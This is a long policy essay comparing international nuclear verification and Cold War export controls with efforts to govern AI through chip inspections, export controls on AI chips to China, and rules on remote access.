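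The agency responded by using powers it had neglected, such as swabbing surfaces to test for particles of nuclear material. It also drew up the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement whose model text dates from 1997. A state that accepts it must declare more, including uranium mines and workshops that make centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium. Inspectors can visit these places at 24 hours' notice and, with some restrictions, take samples anywhere in the country. But the protocol is voluntary, and many states have not adopted it.

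The International Atomic Energy Agency's ordinary safeguards missed secret projects in Iraq, Iran, Libya and Syria. The agency concluded that a Syrian building had very likely been a reactor only several years after Israel bombed it, and it still relies on tips from national intelligence services to find undeclared sites. Afina and Lewis (2023) therefore overstate its record in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* when they call it extraordinarily successful, with the exception of Iraq.

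States with the Additional Protocol have a better record, but few of them have tested the protocol. Inspectors found uranium particles at three suspect sites in Iran, but they could not learn exactly what had happened there because Iran's cooperation was limited. In its report for 2021, the IAEA had not yet ruled out undeclared activity in 60 of the 132 states with the protocol in force.

For an AI agency, too, checking a data centre that a government has declared would be easier than finding one it has hidden. How much easier depends on what a hidden data centre looks like from outside.

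### Chips as the counterpart of uranium

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that chips are the best thing for an AI regulator to count. It compares the production of nuclear material with the production of AI models. Mills turn mined uranium ore into a concentrate called yellowcake, and enrichment then yields either reactor fuel or bomb material. Similarly, factories turn raw materials into chips, and developers use the chips to train models, some of which may exceed a dangerous level of ability. Both processes are slow and expensive, and inspectors could watch them.

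Chips are easier to control than nuclear equipment in one respect. Each dual-use good listed by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting countries, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. But one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. A regulator could also leave most computing unregulated, because AI chips for data centres made up less than 1 per cent of all high-end chips in 2022.

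Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that the parallel is inexact. A chip does the processing, so it corresponds more closely to a centrifuge than to uranium, and a data centre corresponds to an enrichment plant. The trained model would then be the enriched uranium. IAEA inspectors can weigh the enriched uranium as well as examine the centrifuges, while a regulator who counts chips knows only about the machines. Chips are also not radioactive, so radiation detectors at ports cannot pick them out of a shipment.

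Horowitz and Kahn reject the comparison altogether. They argue that AI depends on no input like plutonium or enriched uranium that suppliers can keep out of everyone else's hands. They cite the smuggling of Nvidia chips to China as evidence, and they expect Chinese companies to learn to make advanced chips themselves. Smuggling is weak evidence for such a broad claim, because nuclear equipment is smuggled too, and North Korea built its bombs partly with the help of illegal supply networks. Chinese production would be a more serious problem, because if China had its own complete supply chain, nobody could count its chips without its consent.

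### The footprint of one training run

Steven Koonin, a physicist and former under secretary for science at the US Department of Energy, goes further in *Regulating AI Development* (2026). He argues that a national AI programme has no seismic or atmospheric signature "nor any unique observable footprint". He writes that a determined developer needs only a credit card and a cloud account, and that a bedroom or a bunker can serve as a laboratory, which, if true, would leave inspectors with nothing to visit.

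A rough calculation can test this claim. Training a recent frontier model could plausibly take 10²⁷ operations, each a single multiplication or addition. A leading AI chip from 2022 performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations per second, and perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ in practice.

- The run needs 10²⁷ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹² seconds of work by a single chip.
- A period of 100 days contains 8.64 million seconds.
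- To finish in 100 days, the developer therefore needs about 290,000 chips.

If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, the site needs about 400 megawatts, as much as a medium-sized power station produces. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 140 data centres above 100 megawatts existed in 2023. Chips two or three times as fast would reduce the number of chips needed to between about 100,000 and 145,000, still far too many to run in a home. The developer would have to buy the chips from one of very few suppliers, arrange a large power connection and put up buildings that satellites can photograph.

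Koonin's own example is much smaller: a model with 70 billion weights, trained on rented machines. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight for each fragment of text. With 15 trillion fragments, the amount Meta used for a model of that size in 2024, the total is 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. That requires about 1,800 chips running for 100 days and drawing 2.5 megawatts, which a large data centre could supply without anyone outside noticing.

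Koonin is therefore right about models of this size but wrong about the frontier, where a project leaves a very large footprint. His word "unique" is easier to defend, because a satellite image can show that a country has the means to train a frontier model, but not whether the chips are training one or serving customers. Nuclear inspectors solve a similar problem by going inside enrichment plants, where the centrifuges that make reactor fuel can also make bomb material if the operator rearranges them.

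A developer could try to hide the run by splitting it across 29 sites with 10,000 chips each, or by using 29,000 chips for 1,000 days. Rivals would probably be far ahead by the end of the slower run. Using many sites is more promising for the developer, although Sastry and colleagues judged in 2024 that training across very large numbers of scattered machines was not yet technically feasible. Neither method would hide the chip purchases from a regulator who tracked sales.

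The finished model is much harder to control. A connection that carries 10 gigabits per second can copy a one-terabyte weights file in about 13 minutes. Thirteen chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each can hold the whole model. A small group with a stolen copy would need far fewer chips than a company that serves millions of customers.

Nuclear accounting methods cannot detect the copying of model weights, because they rely on theft leaving less material behind. If someone steals 8 kg of plutonium from a plant, its accounts come up 8 kg short at the end of the period. Copying a weights file leaves the original in place, and inspectors who count the chips will still find all of them.

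Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that this significantly limits the comparison. Information about bomb design has also spread, but it has often been of little use to people without the material and practical skill to build a bomb. Published model weights, by contrast, are ready to use. Inspecting chips would therefore achieve little unless developers also protected their weights from theft and did not publish the most dangerous ones.

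### When training gets cheaper

Researchers keep finding ways to reach the same level of ability with less computation. Suppose the amount needed falls by two-thirds each year. A model that needs 290,000 chips today would need about 97,000 after one year, 11,000 after three and 1,200 after five. By then the project would be smaller than Koonin's example, and his description would fit it. If the amount only halved each year, the model would need about 9,000 chips after five years.

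The largest projects might remain visible to inspectors, because developers have so far used efficiency gains to train bigger models. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the computation used to train top models grew by a factor of 1.5 billion in fourteen years. Inspectors could therefore keep monitoring the most advanced models while people they could not detect became able to build models with older but still dangerous abilities.

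Al Ramiah and colleagues want governments to be able to halt any training run above a set amount of computation. Because a fixed limit would soon be out of date, they suggest that experts revise it regularly, using broad tests of models' abilities. If a new model matched an older one with a tenth of the computation, for example, the experts could lower the limit. But each reduction would bring more universities and ordinary companies under the rule, and eventually there would be too many sites to inspect.

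This difficulty is much smaller for uranium inspectors. Better design can reduce the plutonium in a bomb, but only within physical limits, and even critics of the 8 kg figure would cut it by a factor of eight at most. Sastry and colleagues conclude that controls on computing can influence when a capability spreads and who gets it first, but probably not whether it spreads. They want society to use the delay to build defences. This aim is reasonable but more modest than that of the NPT, which was to stop the spread of nuclear weapons for good.

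### Looking inside without learning secrets

Inspectors can learn what a data centre could do by counting its chips, but they must examine the computations it has run to find out how it was used. Companies and armed forces have strong reasons to refuse such an examination, because their software is valuable and a foreign inspector may be a spy.

The United States and the Soviet Union handled this problem in stages. Soviet negotiators rejected inspections in the early 1970s because they feared espionage, so the first treaties to limit nuclear arms relied on satellites. After 1987, each side let the other station 30 monitors outside a missile factory. The monitors checked any departing vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile but could not enter the plant. Under New START, a 2010 treaty on long-range weapons, inspectors counted the warheads on a missile through a soft cover that concealed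 their design.

Baker hopes that chips could provide similar protection. Each chip would keep a log of its activity that nobody could alter without leaving evidence. He draws on a technical proposal by Yonadav Shavit, in which the chip would occasionally record a short digital fingerprint of the weights it was working on. The developer would keep records of the training run, and an inspector could check these records against the fingerprints. Random sampling would make inspection affordable. If someone had tampered with 1 per cent of 290,000 chips, an inspector who examined 230 of them would have a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one that had been tampered with.

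On this basis, Baker estimates that computing inspections would cost about as much as nuclear ones, or less. He is optimistic only if engineers first develop secure, cheap methods that protect secrets, and governments set up a limited inspection system that they can strengthen later. The IAEA's inspections grew this way, starting with research reactors and covering all declared plants only after years of experience.

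Some of the technical work has begun. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, describes a demonstration by the non-profit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic. The participants inspected a program together and then ran it on private data from several organisations without revealing the data to one another. Software has an advantage over human inspectors here because programmers can write it to retain only the answer. But these participants wanted the exchange to work, whereas a government that meant to cheat might tamper with its chips or leave some undeclared. A program that runs only on declared machines would not reveal that.

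### Who decides what counts as dangerous

Even with perfect access, inspectors would still need a rule to apply. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, agree that chips are a finite input, as uranium is, but see no other important similarities. They argue that there are "hard lines" between peaceful and military nuclear work, because a power station can run without bomb-grade uranium or separated plutonium, and that AI has no such line.

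Röhrlich disputes their account of nuclear technology. She writes that most proliferation crises were arguments over where the line between peaceful and military use lay, and that governments drew it through political, legal and technical negotiation. The facts support her. France separates plutonium to make reactor fuel, some research reactors use highly enriched uranium, and Iran has always maintained that its enrichment is peaceful. She adds that states adopted the controls they could agree on, which were not necessarily the most reliable ones. One example is the long delay before inspectors could look for secret plants.

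But nuclear negotiators could base their limits on enrichment, the proportion of uranium-235 in the uranium, which a laboratory can measure. Most power stations use uranium enriched to 3 to 5 per cent, while a bomb maker wants about 90 per cent. An AI treaty could limit training computation in the same way, but this would be a much poorer guide to danger. Two models trained with the same number of operations may differ greatly in how much they could help someone make a pathogen, depending on the data and the later stages of training.

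### Rivals who inspect each other

The IAEA may also be the wrong nuclear precedent for the countries that matter most. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda, 2026), an essay by the nuclear weapons analyst Ankit Panda and James McKeon, distinguishes two kinds of verification that people in AI often conflate. The IAEA checks that a state's civilian nuclear programmes stay civilian. Under an arms control treaty, rival states check that each other's weapons or tests stay within agreed limits. The NPT exempts the five leading nuclear powers from compulsory inspection. An AI agency that exempted the United States and China would have hardly any frontier developers left to inspect.

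Panda and McKeon write that the main obstacles to nuclear verification were political, although technology also imposed limits. Daley (2026) recounts an episode in *Proving the Negative* that supports them. In early 1963, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to police a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Inspections were needed because instruments could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but neither number came from a technical expert. Later that year, the two governments settled for a treaty that did not ban underground tests.

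Panda and McKeon advise AI researchers to avoid planning only for the worst case, to define terms carefully, and to prepare the technical work before politicians are interested. Negotiators of an AI agreement would have to define which chips count, whether several smaller runs on the same model count as one large run, and whether to include computation after the initial training. Some in the industry support preparing early. According to amodo, in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, leading figures from the major AI developers asked the US government on 28 July 2026 to back work on tools for pacing automated AI development.

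Koonin gives two reasons to doubt that governments would keep such an agreement, even if they could verify it. First, he thinks the history of climate agreements shows that countries obey international rules when compliance requires little sacrifice and abandon them when it requires more, and AI brings military as well as economic power. Second, AI has so many benefits that he thinks voters would not tolerate restraint for long. He argues that countries would have to give up better cancer diagnosis and faster drug development under an AI treaty, rather than weapons of mass destruction as under a nuclear treaty.

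Koonin's point about self-interest is sound, but it does not rule out agreements between rivals. The Soviet Union was a secretive dictatorship with much at stake, and it still accepted inspectors at its missile bases. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles had been in force for 26 years before the United States accused Russia of secretly developing a banned missile. He also assumes that authoritarian states could ignore an AI agreement without being detected, which is doubtful for projects that need hundreds of thousands of chips.

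The argument about benefits is weaker. Nuclear technology also had attractive civilian uses, and the founders of the nuclear regime made access to them part of the bargain. A limit on the largest new training runs would likewise leave hospitals free to use existing models, although they would have to wait longer for better ones. Koonin favours narrower agreements, for example on AI systems that design biological weapons or attack the command of nuclear forces. He also wants American developers to keep detailed safety records for a government body to examine.

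Among other critics, Horowitz and Kahn recommend standards bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization, while Afina and Lewis suggest an agency modelled on the UN's climate science panel, which assesses evidence but does not carry out inspections. Such bodies are easier to create and would suit many ordinary uses of AI. But airlines follow common standards partly because they want to land in other countries, and a government with a secret military model has no comparable reason to cooperate. Afina and Lewis also wrote in 2023 that there was no hard scientific evidence of catastrophic risk from AI. Since then, Anthropic's Mythos model has found serious flaws in software that runs much of the world's infrastructure. This makes the danger to national security much less hypothetical, though it does not show that AI threatens human survival.

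In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) sees Mythos as a reason for the United States and China to negotiate at once. He compares the American lead in AI to the country's monopoly on the atomic bomb from 1945 to 1949. He fears that China might respond to its weakness by taking control of the sea around Taiwan, and so of TSMC's factories. In his view, the two governments should use their joint dominance of advanced AI to create a non-proliferation regime for models at the level of Mythos, and companies should stop releasing ever stronger models to the public.

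Ferguson expects China to be more willing to discuss limits than the Soviet Union was. Soviet leaders did not want to discuss limits on their arsenal until they had caught up, but he thinks China should want talks because it is behind and therefore exposed to an American attack. It is at least as plausible that being behind would make China less willing, because a limit at the level of Mythos would fix its inferiority in place. Some scholars believe Soviet leaders saw the Baruch Plan the same way. Diplomats have also made little progress on the narrower subject of how AI and nuclear weapons are connected. The Arms Control Association's *Emerging Technologies and the NPT* (2026) reports that the treaty's review conference that year failed to address it.

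Negotiating time is also a difficulty for a regime tied to one level of ability. Ferguson cites Anthropic's estimate that open-source models and foreign programmes would match Mythos within 6 to 18 months. After the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme, governments took six years to agree on the text of the Additional Protocol, even though they already had a treaty, an agency and trained inspectors.

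## Export controls: from Cold War embargo lists to AI chips

A government can restrict its own exporters without the consent of the buyer's country, whereas an inspection treaty needs the consent of the country being inspected. But the restriction works only if other countries that make the same goods cooperate, because a buyer refused in one country will try another. The United States organised this cooperation against the Soviet bloc from 1949 to 1994. Since October 2022 it has been trying to keep advanced AI chips from China.

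### How CoCom worked

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, known as CoCom, began in 1949. Its members, eventually 17, included the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan. Delegates met in Paris to agree on lists of goods that no member would sell to the Soviet Union and its allies. One list covered arms and another nuclear equipment. The third, which caused most of the arguments, covered dual-use industrial goods such as computers, telephone systems and machine tools. A related body, ChinCom, ran a stricter embargo against China.

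CoCom never had a treaty. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno, 2025) describes it as a gentlemen's agreement, which suited governments that wanted to play down their discrimination against Soviet trade. Each member enforced the lists through its own laws and customs officers, and CoCom had no power to punish members that failed to enforce them. Only the United States also tried to control what foreign buyers did with its goods after buying them.

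Every member had to agree to any change or exception to the lists. A member whose company wanted to sell a listed item could argue that the item had lost its military importance or was unlikely to reach the armed forces. Governments still approved thousands of exceptions a year during the détente of the 1970s, and when Washington asked for more, its allies did too. The Nixon administration let an American company, Bryant Grinder, sell machines for making precision ball bearings, which probably helped the Soviet Union improve the guidance of its missiles.

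### Toshiba, Kongsberg and the quiet submarines

The best-known breach came in the early 1980s, when Toshiba Machine of Japan sold Soviet buyers large milling machines for shaping ships' propellers. The Norwegian state-owned arms maker Kongsberg supplied the computers that controlled them. Propellers with very precisely curved blades make less noise, which makes a submarine harder to track.

Both exports needed a licence and received one on the basis of false paperwork. Galeev and Sastry report in *The Cold War History of Export Controls* that Norway's trade ministry recorded the computers as spare parts for a civilian plant, and Japan's recorded the milling machines as an older model that CoCom did not restrict. The suppliers kept adjusting the software at the Soviet site until 1984. The machines ended up in a Leningrad shipyard.

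Toshiba had turned the Soviet buyers down before, but it changed its mind after learning that French firms were already selling them similar equipment. France later defended those sales by arguing that the machines were only slightly above the permitted limits and that CoCom "did not work very well".

The affair became public in 1987, after American analysts noticed how quiet Soviet submarines had become. The machines were probably not the only cause, since the submarines had begun to improve before the machines arrived. Congress banned imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading company for three years, and barred their parent companies from US government contracts. Galeev and Sastry know of no other breach that provoked such a harsh response, and they think American anxiety about Japanese competition was part of the reason.

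### What the embargo achieved

Lind and Mastanduno draw three lessons from CoCom, all discouraging for anyone who wants to repeat it. The first is that control lists grow. Officials started with goods of clear military value, but a modern army depends on the civilian economy, so almost any advanced product could seem dangerous. Presidents also used controls to punish Soviet conduct, such as the invasion of Afghanistan, and members of Congress attacked anyone who seemed lenient. In the 1980s the Pentagon still insisted on restricting personal computers that anyone could buy in a shop. Longer lists were harder to enforce and gave allies more reason to cheat.

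Their second lesson is that the Soviet Union obtained key technologies anyway. By the early 1980s about 1,000 KGB officers were working to acquire Western technology through bribery, front companies and agents inside firms. In 1982 the deputy director of the CIA estimated that intelligence operations had supplied about 75 per cent of the militarily significant Western technology in Soviet hands. The Pentagon calculated that the American lead in microelectronics had shrunk from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years in the mid-1980s.

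The third lesson is that export controls can divide allies. European governments wanted to trade with the East, and the United States wanted to restrict that trade. When American officials lost patience, they applied US law to companies in allied countries, which caused serious quarrels within NATO.

Others judge CoCom more favourably. Galeev and Sastry write that it worked "for all intents and purposes", although they later call its results mixed. Philip Hanson, who studied Soviet purchases of Western technology, concluded that the embargo probably held back Soviet military development. In 1978 Maurice Mountain, who ran the Pentagon's export control programme, credited controls on electronics with contributing to an American lead of two to five years.

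The two assessments conflict less than they seem to. The CIA's figure of 75 per cent covers how the Soviet Union got the technology it had, not what it wanted and failed to get. Spying also takes time and money, and a stolen machine comes without spare parts or an engineer to explain it. CoCom clearly did not keep advanced technology from the Soviet Union. It may well have delayed its arrival, but nobody can say by how much, because the Soviet economy was so bad at using what it acquired. Galeev and Sastry found that a truck factory, the state tourist agency and the Soviet Olympic Committee all competed for the same IBM computer. Lind and Mastanduno consider this inefficiency a more important obstacle than the embargo, and they are worried because China is not similarly inefficient.

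CoCom closed in 1994. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, has 42 members, including Russia, and is not directed at any country. Members exchange information and share a control list, but each decides for itself which exports to allow. The United States could not use such a body against China, so it began with its own laws and then negotiated with one supplier country at a time.

### The limits on AI chips

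The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control office, issued the first broad controls on AI chips on 7 October 2022. It needed a way to distinguish the chips in AI data centres from those in ordinary computers. The score it now uses multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each value the chip works on. Nvidia's A100 can perform 624 trillion operations per second on 8-bit values, so it scores 624 × 8 = 4,992, which was above the limit of 4,800.

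At first, the rule applied only to chips that could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia therefore made the A800 and H800 for China, which calculated as fast as the forbidden chips but had slower connections. BIS closed this gap in October 2023 by dropping the connection test, and also added a measure of performance per unit of chip area. Nvidia then designed the H20, which scores just below 2,400, the lower of two limits.

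| Nvidia chip | Score | Sales to China |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | Restricted since October 2022 |
| H800 | 15,832 | Legal until October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | Legal until April 2025, and again from that summer under licence |
| H200 | 15,832 | Possible under licence since January 2026 |
| B200 | about 36,000 | Licence normally refused |

With a published limit, manufacturers know exactly what they may sell. This helps lawful trade, but it also let Nvidia design chips that met the rule and were still useful for AI. Chinese firms could link many weaker chips together, though they would spend more on electricity and hardware.

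The 2022 rules also restricted the equipment for making advanced chips. Japan and the Netherlands, which make much of it, added their own restrictions later, and Chinese firms used the delay to stockpile older lithography machines, which print circuits with deep ultraviolet light. They could not buy ASML's newer machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light. In 2023 the Chinese manufacturer SMIC surprised American officials by using the older machines to make an advanced processor for a Huawei phone, though many of the chips it makes this way are faulty.

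BIS kept extending the controls. In October 2023 it required licences for shipments to another 43 countries, to stop resale to China. In December 2024 it added 24 types of manufacturing equipment, some software, and high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor. It also made wider use of a rule that applies American controls to foreign goods made with American technology, and no ally has an equivalent rule.

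The most ambitious extension was the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in its last days, in January 2025. It would have sorted all countries into tiers with different licensing terms and controlled the weights of some advanced models. Chip companies and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The text stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months without a replacement. Companies disagreed about which requirements still applied, especially to sales to Chinese firms' foreign subsidiaries. An industry source in The Next Web's *US moves to close the loophole* estimated that hundreds of thousands of advanced chips may have reached Chinese-linked companies abroad during this period. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) eventually issued guidance stating that such sales had required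 a licence all along.

### Selling the H200

On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a chip about six times as powerful as the H20. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set the terms. It replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for chips that score below 21,000 on the Bureau's measure of processing performance and stay under a limit on memory speed. The seller must show that the exports will not delay American customers' orders. Shipments of a product to China may not exceed half of its shipments within the United States. An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment, and the buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely.

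The Institute for Progress (2026), an American think tank, estimated that the rule could allow sales of up to a million chips to China, with about four times the computing power of all the chips China could make that year. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, objected that the decision would ease Chinese developers' most pressing shortage. They also argued that it would not create the lasting dependence on American chips that was supposed to justify the sales, because China was still determined to build its own. They doubted that American officials could check who used a chip once it was in China.

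Few H200 chips reached China. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress that exports had been "minimal" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). In November the researcher Erich Grunewald put the total at only about 40,000 (*What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, 2026). Chinese policy explains the low number better than American reluctance does. Tang and Tran cite reports that Chinese officials told companies to avoid foreign chips unless strictly necessary, and made some purchases conditional on buying Chinese chips as well. Kessler, by contrast, pressed his staff to approve sales faster, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

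CoCom seldom faced a buyer that would turn down Western technology. Soviet agencies took whatever Western computers they could get, but the Chinese government is willing to accept a chip shortage now so that its own chipmakers have customers. If the sales were meant to keep China dependent on Nvidia, China could defeat that purpose by not buying.

The change of policy also complicates the first lesson that Lind and Mastanduno draw. They expected the second Trump administration to keep adding to the list, and in its early months it did. It restricted the H20 chip in April 2025 but had reversed itself by August, reportedly in return for Chinese concessions on critical minerals. The list has grown in some areas and shrunk in others, partly because the president treats it as something to trade.

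### Rented chips and the rule of November 2026

A Chinese company can use chips it does not own by renting time on a data centre in Malaysia, sending its data and code over the Internet, and downloading the finished model. This was generally legal as long as neither the chips' owner nor its parent company was headquartered in China. The Soviet Union could not use milling machines remotely in this way, because making propellers in Leningrad required having the machines there.

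Megaspeed, a Singapore company, shows how renting and smuggling chips can overlap. It had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, according to Grunewald, and it rented chips to Alibaba and other Chinese firms. Nvidia audited the company at the US government's request and could not find about 50,000 of the imported chips. Nvidia later said it had located substantially all of them, and Megaspeed denies smuggling any.

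On 19 November 2026 a BIS rule on remote access to chips took effect (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). A seller now needs a licence, anywhere in the world, if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The threshold for "significant" is a combined chip score of 12 million. One H200 scores 15,832, so it takes about 760 of them to reach the threshold, or about 330 of the newer B200.

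Koonin's example of a model with 70 billion weights would take about 240 days to train on 760 chips, compared with 100 days on 1,800. 760 chips would not be enough to train a frontier model. But a customer could stay below the limit at each of several data centres. The rule counts data centres together if they are linked and share work, which should stop a developer from spreading one large training run across them, but it is less clear that it would stop a company from renting unconnected sites for separate experiments. Tang and Tran had warned that regulators might have to set thresholds ten times lower to catch this kind of splitting, and that cloud companies would then have to monitor many more innocent customers.

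The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Commerce Department thinks chips are likely to be diverted. Buyers headquartered in the United States are largely exempt. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence. The rule formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its category for model weights, although the department had used export controls against two of Anthropic's models that June.

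*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports that Chinese companies can still build data centres inside the United States and use them from abroad. Because the chips in these data centres never leave the country, it is doubtful whether export law covers them. The House of Representatives has passed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would settle the question by extending export controls to cloud services.

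### Smuggled chips

The most careful public estimate of chip smuggling is Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). On the supply side, the research group added up the chips in criminal indictments and press investigations, which were equivalent to almost 300,000 H100s (a leading Nvidia chip from 2022). It then corrected for false allegations and undetected smuggling, assuming that about a quarter of the total is detected. On the demand side, it multiplied the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each one sells.

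Combining the two, Epoch estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the AI computing power in the country. Epoch's 90 per cent range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million, mainly because the detection rate is little better than a guess. The estimate leaves out chips rented abroad. Grunewald thinks that smuggled and rented chips together probably provide almost half of China's AI computing power.

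Customs records also suggest that chips are being smuggled into China. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. But trade statistics never match perfectly, and the customs category includes ordinary servers that anyone may sell to China. Nanos and colleagues, whose firm sells data on the chip industry, think that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, that would be about 1.1 million H100s, which is within Epoch's range, though the Nanos estimate includes another year of smuggling.

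Smuggling on this scale proves that enforcement has been weak, but not that the controls have no effect. Smuggled chips can cost 50% more than the list price, or even double it, and buyers would not pay that if Chinese chips were as good or if they could easily get Nvidia's legally.

### Chinese chips and Chinese models

The figures for Chinese chip manufacturing are the best evidence in favour of the controls. Epoch AI expects the AI chips produced in 2026 by Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, to provide less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia's. That figure could fall to about 1 per cent by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory. Since 2022 about 72 per cent of the world's new AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, including the chips China makes itself.

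The controls on equipment and memory probably account for a good part of this. Huawei can design a competitive processor, but it depends on factories without the best lithography machines and on memory that foreign companies are no longer allowed to sell it. But China was behind in chipmaking before 2022, and Nvidia has grown enormously since then for reasons unrelated to export controls. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* also cites Chinese chips' unreliable and poorly documented software as a cause, and American rules didn't create that problem. In the long run the controls may even help Chinese manufacturers by guaranteeing them customers.

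China trails the United States by much less in models than in chips, with its best models some months behind the best American ones. Those Chinese models are also the strongest open-weight models. Sebastian Raschka reported in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, led that category on 3 December.

Lind and Mastanduno cite an earlier Chinese success, DeepSeek's R1 model of January 2025, as a sign that scarcity may be making Chinese engineers more inventive. That is possible, but there are at least two other possible explanations for a small gap. Chinese developers may be able to learn enough from published research to follow closely with fewer chips, or they may have had more American chips than the rules intended. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that an earlier Kimi model drew American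 officials' attention to renting. Chinese financing documents indicate that Moonshot also rents banned Nvidia servers inside China, though the company disputes this.

To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to know which chips trained which models, and companies rarely publish that. Test scores may also not reflect the effects of a shortage, because a company can concentrate its chips on training one excellent model and then have too few left to serve customers or try out new ideas. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together. A shortage of chips may be one reason, although low prices and free open-weight models would also keep revenue down.

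The evidence therefore supports a conclusion similar to the favourable verdict on CoCom. The controls have probably reduced the computing power available to Chinese developers and made it more expensive, without keeping them far behind the frontier. Whether a delay of months justifies the controls depends on what the United States does with the time and how dangerous the models are.

### Why China is not the Soviet Union

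Today's controls have one advantage over CoCom's. CoCom's lists covered thousands of products from many manufacturers, while the most advanced AI chips depend on a few firms, chiefly Nvidia, TSMC and ASML. Governments can concentrate on those firms, as advocates of chip inspections also hope to do. Lind and Mastanduno accept this advantage but think politics will lead Washington to waste it by extending its restrictions far beyond this chokepoint and losing its partners' support.

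Those partners have much more to lose than they did in the Cold War. Trade with the Soviet bloc never exceeded about 10 per cent of CoCom members' total trade, while China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. China also supplies most of the world's gallium, germanium and graphite, and has repeatedly restricted mineral exports in response to American controls. The Soviet Union sold oil and gas to Western Europe but had no comparable leverage over the electronics industry. The partners also do not all see the same threat. Soviet troops were stationed in the middle of Germany during the Cold War, but the Netherlands now has no reason to fear a Chinese invasion.

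CoCom, the Paris committee that coordinated Cold War export controls, no longer exists. The United States now negotiates with each government separately, which gave Chinese companies time to stockpile lithography machines. It has sometimes secured cooperation by granting waivers, for instance by letting Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC keep supplying their own factories in China.

Another difference is that civilian buyers dominate the market for AI chips. China spent almost $18 billion on H20s between their launch in 2024 and the restriction of April 2025, and nearly all such chips go into commercial data centres. Officials cannot sort them by purpose, as CoCom tried to do, because the same chip can run a shopping assistant or a weapons simulation. Lost sales also leave Nvidia less money to develop its next chip and give it a strong motive to lobby against restrictions. Western makers of milling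 machines had the same motive, but unlike Nvidia, they were rarely among the world's most valuable companies.

### China's draft list

China has begun to write export controls for its own AI. On 16 October 2026 its commerce ministry proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters, as AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). A company would need permission to deploy a restricted model on computers abroad. The ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that its aims included preventing misuse. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

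The draft exempts technology that is already public through research papers or open-source releases, much as American rules came to do for published encryption software. Controlling the weights of models that anyone can already download would have been pointless. New open-source exports would go through a simpler licensing process, so the ministry would keep some control over them.

The draft also does not cover access through websites, apps and programming interfaces. A customer in Brazil could keep sending questions to a restricted Chinese model hosted in China but would need a licence to install it in a Brazilian data centre. This is nearly the reverse of the American rule of November 2026, which restricts Chinese companies' use of chips that stay abroad. The difference makes sense, because a customer who only sends questions to a model does not get its weights, while a company that rents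 enough chips can train a model and keep it.

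## Sanctions: punishing states after a breach

An export control denies a buyer a particular item, whether or not the buyer has done anything wrong. A sanction responds to the conduct of a state, company or person, and can be anything from a frozen bank account to a ban on oil sales or a refused visa. In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997), the political scientist Robert Pape explains that the two need different tests of success. Sanctions are meant to change a government's political conduct by making its country poorer, so they fail if the conduct stays the same. A strategic embargo such as CoCom's withholds critical goods to slow an opponent's military progress, so it can succeed even if the opponent never changes its behaviour.

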